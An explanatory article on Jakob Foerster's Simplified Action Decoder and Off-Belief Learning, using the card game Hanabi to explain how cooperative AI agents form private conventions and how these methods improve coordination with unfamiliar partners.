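# Jakob Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder and Off-Belief Learning

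## Hanabi and the problem of arbitrary conventions

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) and Off-Belief Learning (OBL) are methods for training artificial agents to cooperate when each agent can see something its partner cannot. The agents have no separate communication channel, so they have to pass information through their actions. The central problem is how an agent can act so that a partner it has never met will understand it. OBL addresses this problem by starting from signals that need no prior agreement. SAD addresses the easier problem of helping agents that train together read one another's actions, and outsiders may not be able to decode the resulting signals.

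Jakob Foerster co-developed both methods at Facebook AI Research and is now an associate professor of engineering science at Oxford, where he leads a new government-backed laboratory, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026). His Facebook colleague Hengyuan Hu is the first author of both papers.

### The game

The main test for both methods is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

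On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A play succeeds if the card is the next one that its colour's stack needs. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but zero if it has lost all three lives. Some researchers ignore that last rule and let a failed team keep its points, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

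Hints are too scarce for players to tell each other everything. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate the maximum number in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The team wants to play 25 of the 50 cards, which leaves 25 it could discard. When the deck runs out, at least eight of those 25 are still in the players' hands, so at most 17 discards can recover a token. The team also starts with eight tokens and can gain four by completing stacks (completing the fifth ends the game), so it has at most 29 hints to convey the colour and rank of 25 cards. One hint can cover several cards, but the most informative hint is often not the most useful one at the time. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content.

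This is why Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test of cooperation. Computers had already mastered chess, go and some forms of poker, where a program can look for a strategy that holds up against any opponent. In Hanabi, the value of a strategy depends on how the partner plays. Players also have to reason about why a partner acted, and every signal uses up a turn.

Bard and colleagues split the challenge in two. In the self-play part, one learning process controls all the players and tries to maximize the team's score. In the ad-hoc part, an agent watches ten games that its future teammates play among themselves, then plays one game with them. Bard and colleagues expected self-play to be easier, and it was. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cite a self-play average of 24.61 out of 25 and describe play with unfamiliar partners, especially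 people, as still unsolved.

### Grounded information and convention

Suppose a player points at a card in the partner's hand and says "green". The partner now knows that this card is green and that the other cards in the hand are not. This is grounded information, meaning that it follows from the rules of the game and holds no matter who gave the hint or why, even if the player chose it at random.

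Now suppose the two players have an understanding that they name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play. Then "green" also means "play it". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Off-Belief Learning* to illustrate a convention, which is a meaning that an action has only because the partners share an expectation about when to use it. The rules don't give "green" this second meaning. If the partner does not share the expectation, the green card may be a 4 when the green stack is still empty, and playing it loses a life.

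Actions other than hints can also carry conventional meaning. In *A Cooperative Benchmark*, Bellemare describes a teammate who deliberately discards a valuable red 2. A player who trusts the teammate's skill can conclude that they hold the other red 2 themselves. Conventions can also build on one another. Once both partners expect a hinted card to be played, *not* playing it can signal that something else is more urgent.

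Some conventions are much easier for a stranger to guess than others. Bard and colleagues observed that even beginners confidently play a card after a partial hint, reasoning that their partner probably would not have mentioned it otherwise. One trained agent, by contrast, used a code in which naming a certain colour meant "discard your first card", though any other colour would have served as well. The trouble with trained agents comes mostly from arbitrary conventions like this one.

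### Why agents that train together develop private codes

Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. In Hanabi, the reward is the team's points. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, based on everything it has observed so far. One common way to improve a policy is to estimate Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects after taking it in a given situation, and the action with the highest Q-value is called the greedy action. An agent that always acted greedily might never discover that another action works better, so during training it explores by picking a random action with some probability, usually written ε, which is set to zero in testing.

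The agent also has to estimate what it cannot see, which in Hanabi means its own cards. Its belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible hidden states, based on what it has observed and on how it assumes others acted. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the ideal way to revise a belief after a partner's action, which is Bayes' rule:

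P(state | action) ∝ P(action | state) × P(state)

The first factor on the right is the agent's assumption about its partner's policy. Suppose the green card has a one in four chance of being playable, given everything else the agent knows. If the partner gives the hint equally often whether or not the card is playable, the probability stays at one in four. If the partner gives it nine times in ten when the card is playable and one time in ten when it is not, the probability rises to three in four. If the partner gives it only for playable cards, the card is certainly playable. So the same hint supports three different beliefs, and an agent that plays the card because it assumes the third policy, when its partner is following the first, will lose a life three times out of four.

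In self-play this mismatch never appears. The team members all use the same jointly trained policy in training and in testing, so their assumptions about each other are correct. Their score depends on whether signals and responses match, and any code in which they match will work. Suppose that early in training one player happens to hint blue slightly more often when its partner's oldest card is useless. The partner then does slightly better by discarding its oldest card after a blue hint. This makes hinting blue more useful in those positions, and after enough games the chance habit becomes a convention. A chance habit of hinting yellow would have led to an equally good convention.

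Another training run starts from different random numbers, so different chance events shape its conventions. There are also many equivalent conventions, because swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a policy that treats every colour differently has 119 equivalents that score the same when paired with copies of themselves. Bard and colleagues found different conventions when they inspected their agents. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard. Another, trained with the same algorithm, used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

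They then re-paired ten of these agents. Each had averaged around 20 points or more with its own training partner, but by Bellemare's account the new teams scored only 2 or 3. A simple hand-written strategy that gives hints at random averages 5.1. The new teams presumably did worse than this because the agents acted confidently on meanings their partners had not intended.

Separate runs of Rainbow, a second algorithm in the same study, all reached nearly the same strategy. Its agents mostly hinted rank to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that this happened because a very short memory left the agents few strategies to choose from, and because they all began learning from much the same estimates. But the strategy is still a convention, since the literal content of a rank hint does not include which card is newest. Agreement between runs is therefore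 not enough to show that signals are grounded.

Some language models now have the same problem as the algorithms of 2019. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a lamp at no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob can see for himself, at a penalty of 5. A right guess scores 10 and a wrong one scores -10. Two players who each pick a lamp code at random will average zero, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5. Although the prompts explained that the models would be playing with independent partners, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice switched the lamp on for a cat, even after reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". GPT-5.2 as Bob took "on" to mean dog, and treated that as the natural reading. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B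 and OLMo-3-32B-Think, mostly chose to remove the wall. In a reduced version of Hanabi, too, most failures came from one player assuming a convention that the other did not follow.

### Playing with strangers

Cross-play is the standard way to measure the problem: researchers train several teams separately with the same algorithm, then test agents from different teams with one another. For two teams A and B, with J standing for the average score,

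cross-play(A, B) = ½ [ J(A's first player, B's second player) + J(B's first player, A's second player) ]

The algorithm's cross-play score is the average over all pairs of different teams. The gap between its self-play and cross-play scores indicates how much the agents depend on private codes. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested twelve SAD agents that differed in random seed and, in some cases, network design. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

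Researchers care about how well agents from developers who have never been in contact play together, and they use runs with different seeds as an easy substitute. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this substitute by varying the code-level details of one algorithm, Other-Play, in the cooperative game Yokai. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the noise. The result is reassuring, but they tested only one game and one algorithm, and did not test OBL.

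Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing an algorithm that does well on this measure, so that its independently trained agents play well together the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues posed it in the Other-Play paper by asking which learning rule developers should all adopt if their agents will have to work together in situations nobody can foresee. The developers may agree on the rule beforehand, but not on the policies it produces.

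A game with ten levers illustrates the problem. Two players each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on an arbitrary 1-point lever. Strangers can't tell those nine apart, so if they choose among them, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one both strangers can single out, so it is their best choice, even though self-play would never choose it.

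Exactly what the developers may share is hard to define. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalised the version in which developers share an algorithm but no labels. They proved that an optimal algorithm can still need an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, although the problem was meant to exclude agreeing on such rules in advance. Treutlein and colleagues proposed that developers should share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds.

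Ad-hoc teamwork drops the shared algorithm, so the unfamiliar partners may be people or agents produced by any algorithm. Hu and colleagues argued in the Other-Play paper that cross-play is still informative here, because agents that cannot cooperate with copies from another run of their own algorithm are unlikely to cooperate with a human. Good cross-play is therefore close to a necessary condition, but it is not sufficient. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the lever game, an agent trained to suit a population of self-play partners would learn to pull the 1-point levers at random and would match its partner one time in nine. The ideal zero-shot agent always pulls the 0.9 lever, so it would never match these partners.

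## The Simplified Action Decoder: making actions informative during training

SAD addresses a problem that arises during training, before an agent plays with a stranger. Agents that train together have to develop their signals while they are still exploring, and exploration makes their actions less informative. If an agent always took its greedy action, its partner could rule out every situation in which that action would not have been greedy. When the agent takes some actions at random to explore, its partner can't tell whether a hint reflects what the agent sees or was chosen at random.

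### How exploration blurs a signal

Hu and Foerster work out the size of this effect. Suppose an agent has |U| possible actions and explores with probability ε. In state s it takes action u with probability

P(u | s) = (1 − ε) · 1[u is greedy in s] + ε / |U|

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a teammate who held belief B(s) before the action should then hold the belief

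P(s | u) = P(u | s) B(s) / Σ P(u | s′) B(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible states s′. The greedy part of P(u | s) acts as a filter, because it is zero for every state in which the agent would have preferred another action. The exploration part is the same for all states, so it keeps alive states that the action should have ruled out.

For example, suppose there are ten actions, the teammate gives state A a probability of 0.1, and action u is greedy only in A. If ε is 0.1, the agent takes u with probability 0.91 in state A and 0.01 in any other state. On seeing u, the teammate should raise the probability of A to

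(0.91 × 0.1) / (0.91 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.91

If ε is 0.5, the same calculation gives only 0.55. If the teammate knew that u was the greedy action, the answer would be 1.

Exploration weakens signals about unlikely states the most. If A's prior probability is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the teammate's belief in A rises to only 0.48, even with ε at 0.1. A teammate who can't rely on a signal also gains less by responding to it, which gives the sender less reason to use it.

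### Two actions on every turn

SAD separates the action that an agent tries from the action that its teammates interpret. During training, each turn goes as follows:

1. The agent estimates a Q-value for every legal action and picks out the greedy one.
2. With probability ε it takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the greedy action.
3. The game carries out the chosen action, and the teammates observe it as usual.
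4. On the next turn the teammates also receive the greedy action as an extra input, whether or not the agent took it.

The teammates can therefore update their beliefs on the greedy action, which removes the terms containing ε from the formula. In the example, the probability of A goes to 1 however much the agent explores.

Passing on the greedy action would break the rules of Hanabi in a real game, but agents don't need to do this in testing, because exploration is switched off and the action their teammates see is the greedy action. The program copies that action into the extra input. This follows a common approach in which agents share information freely during training, provided that their final policies can do without it.

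Each agent uses a recurrent neural network instead of calculating the formula. The network carries a summary of the game from turn to turn and learns what to infer from the actions it receives. The formula gives an upper limit on how much such a network could infer from an action.

The extra input particularly strengthens the conventional part of a signal, which is the part a partner can interpret only by knowing when the agent sends it. Suppose an agent's greedy action is to hint red, but it explores and discards a card instead. Its partner learns that the agent would have hinted red, but the grounded part of the hint is missing because the game has not pointed out which cards are red. Apart from the fact that the hint was legal, everything the partner can infer depends on knowing when the agent hints red.

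Hu and Foerster combine the extra input with an existing technique called value decomposition networks (VDN). In the simplest form of multi-agent learning, independent Q-learning, each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, so their random moves distort its estimates of what its own actions are worth. VDN instead estimates a value for the whole team's actions, as a sum with one term per agent:

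Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each agent can maximise the sum by maximising its own term, so it can still choose its action alone. Hu and Foerster also test an optional auxiliary task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

### The costlier predecessor

Foerster, Song and colleagues had already tackled the same conflict with the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), which they introduced in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). BAD works as if the team had a coach who sees only public information. Before each turn, the coach announces a plan that assigns an action to every hand the acting player might see. The player looks at the partner's actual hand and takes the action the plan assigns to it. Since everyone knows the plan, the action rules out every hand to which the plan assigned a different action.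 The team explores by trying different plans, so exploration never turns an action into noise. In practice, the agents do without a coach by each computing the same plan from public information and a shared random seed.

Calculating these beliefs takes a lot of computing. A two-player game can begin with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, so Foerster and colleagues approximated the beliefs card by card and sampled 3,000 hands for each training update. They trained agents in populations of 30, and the best agent learned from 16.3 billion steps. They also had to build knowledge of Hanabi's cards and hints into the belief calculation. SAD needs no explicit beliefs, and Hu and Foerster trained it on a single machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors.

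BAD's signals were conventions too. When one agent hinted red or yellow, the other played its newest card more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the agents' information came through conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. David Wu, who wrote one of the best hand-coded Hanabi programs, looked through some of the games and found most of the hints sensible and explainable. But a partner who has never seen a convention may still misread it, even if people can work it out by studying the games afterwards.

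### What SAD scored

Hu and Foerster first tried SAD on a small game in which two players each receive one of two cards. The first player picks one of three actions, and the second sees that action before picking one too. They can always score 8 without communicating, but the first player's action has to reveal their card for the pair to score 10 every time. Over 100 runs, agents without the extra input averaged about 9.5, which matched BAD, and agents with it averaged 9.97.

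They trained each method on Hanabi 13 times for each number of players. The table gives the average self-play score over the 13 runs, with the best run in parentheses. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 (23.97) | 23.02 (23.69) | 21.99 (22.76) | 20.60 (21.29) |
| VDN | 23.83 (23.96) | 23.71 (23.99) | 23.03 (23.79) | 21.18 (21.80) |
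| SAD (includes VDN) | 23.87 (24.01) | 23.69 (23.93) | 23.27 (23.81) | 22.06 (23.01) |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.02 (24.08) | 23.56 (23.81) | 22.78 (23.47) | 21.47 (22.25) |

SAD's best runs scored 24.08 with two players, 23.93 with three, 23.81 with four and 23.01 with five. Only the two-player run used the auxiliary task. All four scores beat those of earlier learning methods. The margin was small with two players, where BAD had scored 23.92 under the same scoring rule, although Foerster and colleagues had trained it under the more lenient one. With five players, the previous best was 16.80.

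The extra input accounts for only a small part of these gains. Plain VDN already reached 21.80 with five players, and with three players its best run beat SAD's. Hu and Foerster report significant improvements over their baselines for two, four and five players, in either average score or the share of perfect games. In average score alone, SAD's lead over VDN clearly exceeds the variation between runs only with five players, where it is 0.88. The differences may be small because the Hanabi agents explored little. Exploration rates ranged from 0.1 down to almost zero across 80 parallel processes, and by the paper's formula only about 12 of the 80 explored more than 1% of the time.

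For the 2021 Off-Belief Learning paper, Hu and colleagues built a faster training system and reran VDN and SAD ten times with more data. With two players, VDN averaged 24.27 and SAD 24.26; with three, VDN averaged 24.32 and SAD 24.24. They concluded that SAD no longer helped in self-play once the agents had enough data. However, they did not repeat the five-player test, where SAD had helped most.

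A newer result supports the same conclusion. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and does not show agents one another's greedy actions. With two, three, four and five players, these agents averaged 24.51, 24.76, 24.59 and 24.09 in self-play, above SAD's best run in every case.

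Search during the game can also improve on SAD. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA, a search method in which the team first agrees on a policy. Before acting, an agent lists the hands it might hold, given what its partner has done under that policy. It then simulates the rest of the game many times for each legal action and takes the action with the best average result. When one player searched on top of a two-player SAD policy, the average score rose from 24.08 to 24.53. When both players searched, it rose to 24.61, and the share of perfect games went from 56.1% to 75.5%.

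SPARTA depends even more than SAD on knowing one's partner, because the searching player needs the partner's exact policy to work out which hands are possible. If both players search, each has to reproduce the other's search down to the random seed. Lerer and colleagues consider this reasonable for robots that one company builds to work as a team, but an agent in ad-hoc teamwork doesn't know its partner's policy.

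### Readable only to training partners

SAD resolves a conflict that Hu and Foerster describe as one between exploration and "being interpretable". By this they mean that teammates who train together can decode an action, even if outsiders can't. They also use the word "grounded", but for Hanabi's hints, which reveal colours and ranks under the rules. SAD's training doesn't reward agents for keeping to that literal content.

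SAD's drop from 23.97 in self-play to 2.52 in cross-play suggests that its agents don't keep to the literal meaning of hints. Hu and colleagues later found that SAD agents often played cards whose colour and rank were both unknown to them. Playing blindly would normally lose lives, but these agents did very well in self-play, so they must have been getting the information from conventions, such as a red hint that means "play your second card".

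The auxiliary task reduces the problem considerably. With it, SAD agents averaged 17.65 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues suggest that making agents predict the status of their own cards encourages them to act on grounded information. The improvement was a side effect, since Hu and Foerster had added the task to help agents decode their partners' greedy actions.

### Other-Play

Other-Play was a direct attempt to make SAD agents compatible with strangers. It targets conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest value of

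average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways of rearranging the colours.

To train agents on this objective, the program randomly recolours every game separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. If the first player hints red to mean "play your newest card", the partner could see a hint of any colour, so the code fails. But both players still agree on which cards the hint pointed at, so a convention such as "play the card I pointed at" still works. In the lever game from the previous section, the program shuffles the nine 1-point levers and leaves the 0.9 lever in place, so the agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever.

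Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding the auxiliary task raised it to 22.07, and self-play scores stayed at about 24. However, the results depended on network size, as the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another while more complex ones developed different strategies. This qualifies Wolski and colleagues' finding that implementation details made no difference to Other-Play in Yokai. They had also dropped 11 of their 22 implementations from the comparison because the agents played too poorly even with their own training partners.

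Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent from the SAD project, without being told anything about either. The Other-Play games averaged 15.75 points and the self-play games 9.15. Other-Play scored higher in 15 of the 20 same-deck comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in three.

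These averages include points from games in which the players lost all their lives. That happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the strict rule, which scores such games as zero, the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75. The ranking is convincing for so small a test, but the Other-Play agent was still a weak partner. An earlier hand-coded program designed to play with people had also averaged about 15.

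A good cross-play score does not guarantee a good score with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but people scored less than half as much with it.

Other-Play requires developers to know the game's symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn them, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling, but Forkel and colleagues point out that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the method may miss some.

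Forkel and colleagues found another way to improve cross-play that needs no list of symmetries. They gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their policies random during training, then had them take their most probable actions in testing. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, almost the same as self-play. SAD hides the randomness of training from teammates, but here more randomness stopped separate runs from settling on incompatible codes. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to align the runs prevented the agents from learning to play well.

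Other-Play also does not remove arbitrary conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Recolouring the game does not affect this convention, but a new partner has no way to guess it.

A more natural example is the choice between hinting colour and hinting rank. Suppose the red 1 and 2 are on the table and a player has just drawn the red 3. The partner could hint "3" or "red" to mean that the card is playable. Most Other-Play agents settle on rank, but one of the original twelve settled on colour. For the Off-Belief Learning paper, Hu and colleagues trained others to prefer colour by rewarding colour hints early in training. Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 with a rank-hinting partner and 4.05 with a colour-hinting one. Colours and ranks have different roles in the rules, so no relabelling turns one convention into the other,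 and the Other-Play objective permits both.

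## Off-Belief Learning: signalling without a prior agreement

Other-Play removes only some arbitrary conventions. In all conventions, players draw conclusions from their partner's reasons for acting, and Off-Belief Learning (OBL) targets this inference. An OBL agent interprets the game so far as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen every action. It plans its own move assuming that everyone will follow π₁, the policy being learned, from then on.

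In the basic version, π₀ picks every action at random. The agent's belief about the past is deliberately false, because its partner was really following π₁. The method works because every agent holds the same false belief and can rely on the others to hold it too.

### The learning rule

Let h be one player's own history, meaning everything that player has seen and done. Let g be a full history of the game, including the cards the player can't see. B₀(g | h) is the player's belief in g, assuming that everyone has followed π₀ so far. V₁(g) is the expected future reward if everyone follows π₁ from g onwards. Hu and colleagues define the counterfactual value of h as

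V₀→₁(h) = Σ B₀(g | h) · V₁(g)

where the sum runs over every full history that fits what the player has seen. In words, this is the reward the player should expect if π₀ had produced the game so far and π₁ took over now. The Q-value of an action a follows the same pattern:

Q₀→₁(a | h) = Σ B₀(g | h) · [ R(g, a) + Σ P(g′ | g, a) · V₁(g′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward and P is the probability that the game moves on to g′. The agent then chooses by a softmax rule, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability:

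π₁(a | h) = exp(Q₀→₁(a | h) / T) / Σ exp(Q₀→₁(a′ | h) / T)

The temperature T sets how strongly the agent favours the better actions. If one action is worth 5 and the only other is worth 1, the agent takes the better one 98% of the time at T = 1 and 99.97% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the agent always takes the highest-valued action, choosing with equal probability when several tie.

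A random partner chooses each action with the same probability in every state, so by Bayes' rule its choice gives the player no information about the state. The player learns only grounded information. For example, if a green hint points at the second card, that card is green in every full history the player considers.

This stops a private code from forming. Suppose, as before, that a player happens to hint blue more often when its partner's oldest card is useless. An OBL partner decides whether to discard that card by considering all the hands it might hold if the hint had been random. Apart from what the hint literally reveals about colour, the oldest card is no more likely to be useless in those hands than it was before the hint, so the partner doesn't learn to respond to the habit and training doesn't reinforce it.

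The agents still learn to give useful hints, because they treat only past actions as random. When Alice considers telling Bob that his red card is a 3, she predicts his reply using π₁. If Bob then knows that the card is playable, he will play it, so the hint is valuable to her.

This argument does not hold exactly in Hanabi. A hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand, and so does the chance that a random player gives any particular hint. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured the extra information this gives away in simulated games with random hinters. The effect was small, with players' cards failing between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points less often than the hints' literal content predicted.

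### The pet game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with the cat-or-dog game, which Hayler and colleagues later adapted for language models. Bob tries to guess whether the pet behind a barrier is a cat or a dog, which are equally likely. A correct guess wins 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, and the players share all gains and losses. Alice can signal to Bob with a light bulb without losing points, or lose 5 points to remove the barrier. She can also bail out, which ends the game with 1 point, and Bob can bail out for 0.5 points instead of guessing.

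Under OBL, if Bob sees only the light, he treats its setting as random, so a guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 and he bails out for 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, he sees the pet and earns 10. Alice can predict both replies. The light is worth 0.5 to her, bailing out is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier. Every training run reaches this policy, so agents from different runs also score 5 together.

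In self-play, Alice and Bob learn to use the light as a free code and score 10. Two agents from different runs score 10 if their codes happen to match and −10 if they don't.

A cognitive hierarchy is another way to avoid arbitrary codes. It also starts from a random policy, but each level learns the best response to the players below it. At level 1, Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options, whatever he sees:

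| Alice's action | Value if Bob follows the OBL policy | Value if Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Set the light | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | −4.83 |
| Bail out | 1 | 1 |

She therefore bails out. Showing the pet to a random Bob wastes 5 points, since he won't use what he sees. OBL avoids this problem because Alice expects Bob to *respond* sensibly, even though he will treat her action as random.

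Without the option to remove the barrier, Alice would have no grounded way to communicate and would bail out, because the light has no meaning until the players agree on one. OBL's first level does not use codes that depend on such an agreement, even when they are the only way to communicate.

Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) used this property in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze, a sender knows which of two exits is correct and has to find a working phone booth to tell a receiver. They first trained the agents with OBL, so that the agents could find the booths without settling what the messages meant, and then switched to other algorithms to establish those meanings. To draw the agents to the booths in the first stage, they had to add a reward for being where one agent's actions could affect what the other observed.

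### Four theorems and their limits

Hu and colleagues prove four results for games in which players take turns and the number of turns is bounded.

For a given π₀ and a fixed temperature above zero, there is exactly one OBL policy. The proof works backwards from the last turn, where the Q-values depend only on the immediate reward and B₀, which are both fixed. The softmax rule turns these values into one set of probabilities, even if some actions tie. On the turn before, the Q-values also depend on the policy on the last turn, which is already determined. The same step repeats back to the first turn.

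In self-play, the dependence is circular instead of a chain. What a player should believe on the last turn depends on how the team acted earlier, and how the team should act earlier depends on what the player will believe. Several codes can satisfy both conditions. OBL avoids this circularity because B₀ does not depend on π₁.

Uniqueness also means that π₁ keeps any symmetry of the game that π₀ respects, without anyone having to list the symmetries. If π₀ treated red and blue alike but π₁ did not, swapping the colours in π₁ would produce a second OBL policy, which the theorem rules out.

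A team that follows π₁ scores at least as well as a team that follows π₀, apart from a loss that vanishes as the temperature goes to zero. If a team follows π₀ for some number of turns and then switches to π₁, the belief B₀ is correct at the switch, because π₀ produced the game so far. Switching one turn earlier therefore can't lower its expected score, except through the randomness of the softmax rule. Repeating this argument moves the switch back to the first turn, so that the team follows π₁ throughout.

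If π₀ ignores all private information, OBL produces an optimal grounded policy as the temperature goes to zero. This is the best policy for a team whose members infer nothing from one another's choices and expect their teammates to infer nothing either.

The agents can use π₁ as a new π₀ and apply OBL again. If repeating this leads to a policy that no longer changes, the agents' belief that π₀ chose the past actions becomes true, because π₀ is now the policy they play. This policy is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone. That amount also goes to zero as the temperature does.

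An equilibrium is not necessarily the best one available. In the pet game, applying OBL a second time changes nothing. When the softmax rule occasionally makes Alice use the light, she turns it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob still learns nothing from it. The team stays at 5 points, although a shared code would earn 10.

The theorems are also limited in scope. Developers have to agree on the temperature, because different temperatures give different policies. The proof works backward from the last turn, so it doesn't cover games without one. If players move simultaneously, someone has to convert the game into turns by letting one player choose first and hiding that choice from the other, and the order can change the result.

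For example, suppose A and B each choose X or Y, with these team scores:

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses X | 10 | 0 |
| A chooses Y | 4 | 8 |

If B goes second, B assumes that A chose at random. X then averages 7 and Y averages 4, so B chooses X. A can predict this and also chooses X, for 10 points. If A goes second, X averages 5 and Y averages 6, so both players choose Y, for 8 points.

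Players who follow a unique policy may still have to guess what their partner will do. In the lever game from the first section, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each 1-point lever is worth an expected 0.1 points and the 0.9-point lever is worth 0.09. At a low temperature, the second player picks among the nine 1-point levers at random, and the first player, expecting this, does the same. They average 0.11 points, whereas players using Other-Play earn 0.9.

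### How higher levels bring conventions back

Applying OBL once to the random policy gives level 1, the grounded policy. Using level 1 as π₀ gives level 2, and so on. Agents at each level interpret their partner's past actions as if the partner were playing one level lower.

From level 2 onwards, the agents can infer information from one another's choices. A grounded Alice gives hints where they help most, so she has reason to point at playable cards more often than a random player would. Bob starts treating this pattern as evidence at level 2. Suppose his green card has a one in four chance of being playable, and level-1 Alice gives the green hint three times as often when it is. After the hint, level-2 Bob puts that chance at one in two. Level-2 Alice knows that Bob is now more likely to play the cards she points at, so she has more reason to avoid pointing at dangerous ones. This makes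 the same hint stronger evidence at level 3.

The result is a convention, but it developed because the hint's literal content was useful, so separate training runs should arrive at the same one. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), a post co-written by Hu and Foerster, describes the agents at these levels as "sharing a common trace of reasoning" that begins with the grounded policy. Only level 1 is strictly grounded.

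### Training OBL agents for Hanabi

The most direct way to train an OBL agent is to play π₀ up to some turn and then switch to π₁. This works badly in Hanabi, because random players soon lose their three lives and almost never reach the later stages of a good game.

Hu and colleagues therefore use a learned belief model. This is a neural network that takes a player's history and predicts the player's own hand, card by card. It learns from games played by π₀, in which the program knows the true hands. Training π₁ then goes as follows:

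1. The agents play a real game with the current version of π₁.
2. On each turn, the belief model draws a hand that the acting player might hold if π₀ had produced the history. Replacing the real hand with this one creates a *fictitious state*.
3. The program carries out the player's action in the fictitious state and lets the partner reply according to π₁. This *fictitious transition* ends at the first player's next turn.
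4. The rewards from the fictitious transition, plus the best Q-value at its end, become the target for the Q-value of the action.
5. The real game continues with the real cards.

In the two-player game, the target is

r′₁ + γ · r′₂ + γ² · max Q(a | h′)

where r′₁ and r′₂ are the rewards from the player's action and the partner's reply, h′ is the player's history at the end of the fictitious transition, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The real games take the agents to positions that competent players reach. The redrawn hands remove any link between the partner's earlier choices and the cards, except for the link that π₀ would have created.

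### What OBL scored, and how grounded it was

In two-player Hanabi, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, while level-4 agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76. Agents from different runs therefore scored almost as well together as agents from the same run, whereas SAD agents had dropped to 2.52 in cross-play. Level-1 agents scored about three points lower than level-4 agents, which is roughly what a team loses by ignoring everything that a partner's choices imply.

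Hu and colleagues also found that level 1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of over 60% of the cards they played. The rest were not necessarily guesses or coded signals, since a player can, for instance, safely play any 1 at the start of the game without knowing its colour.

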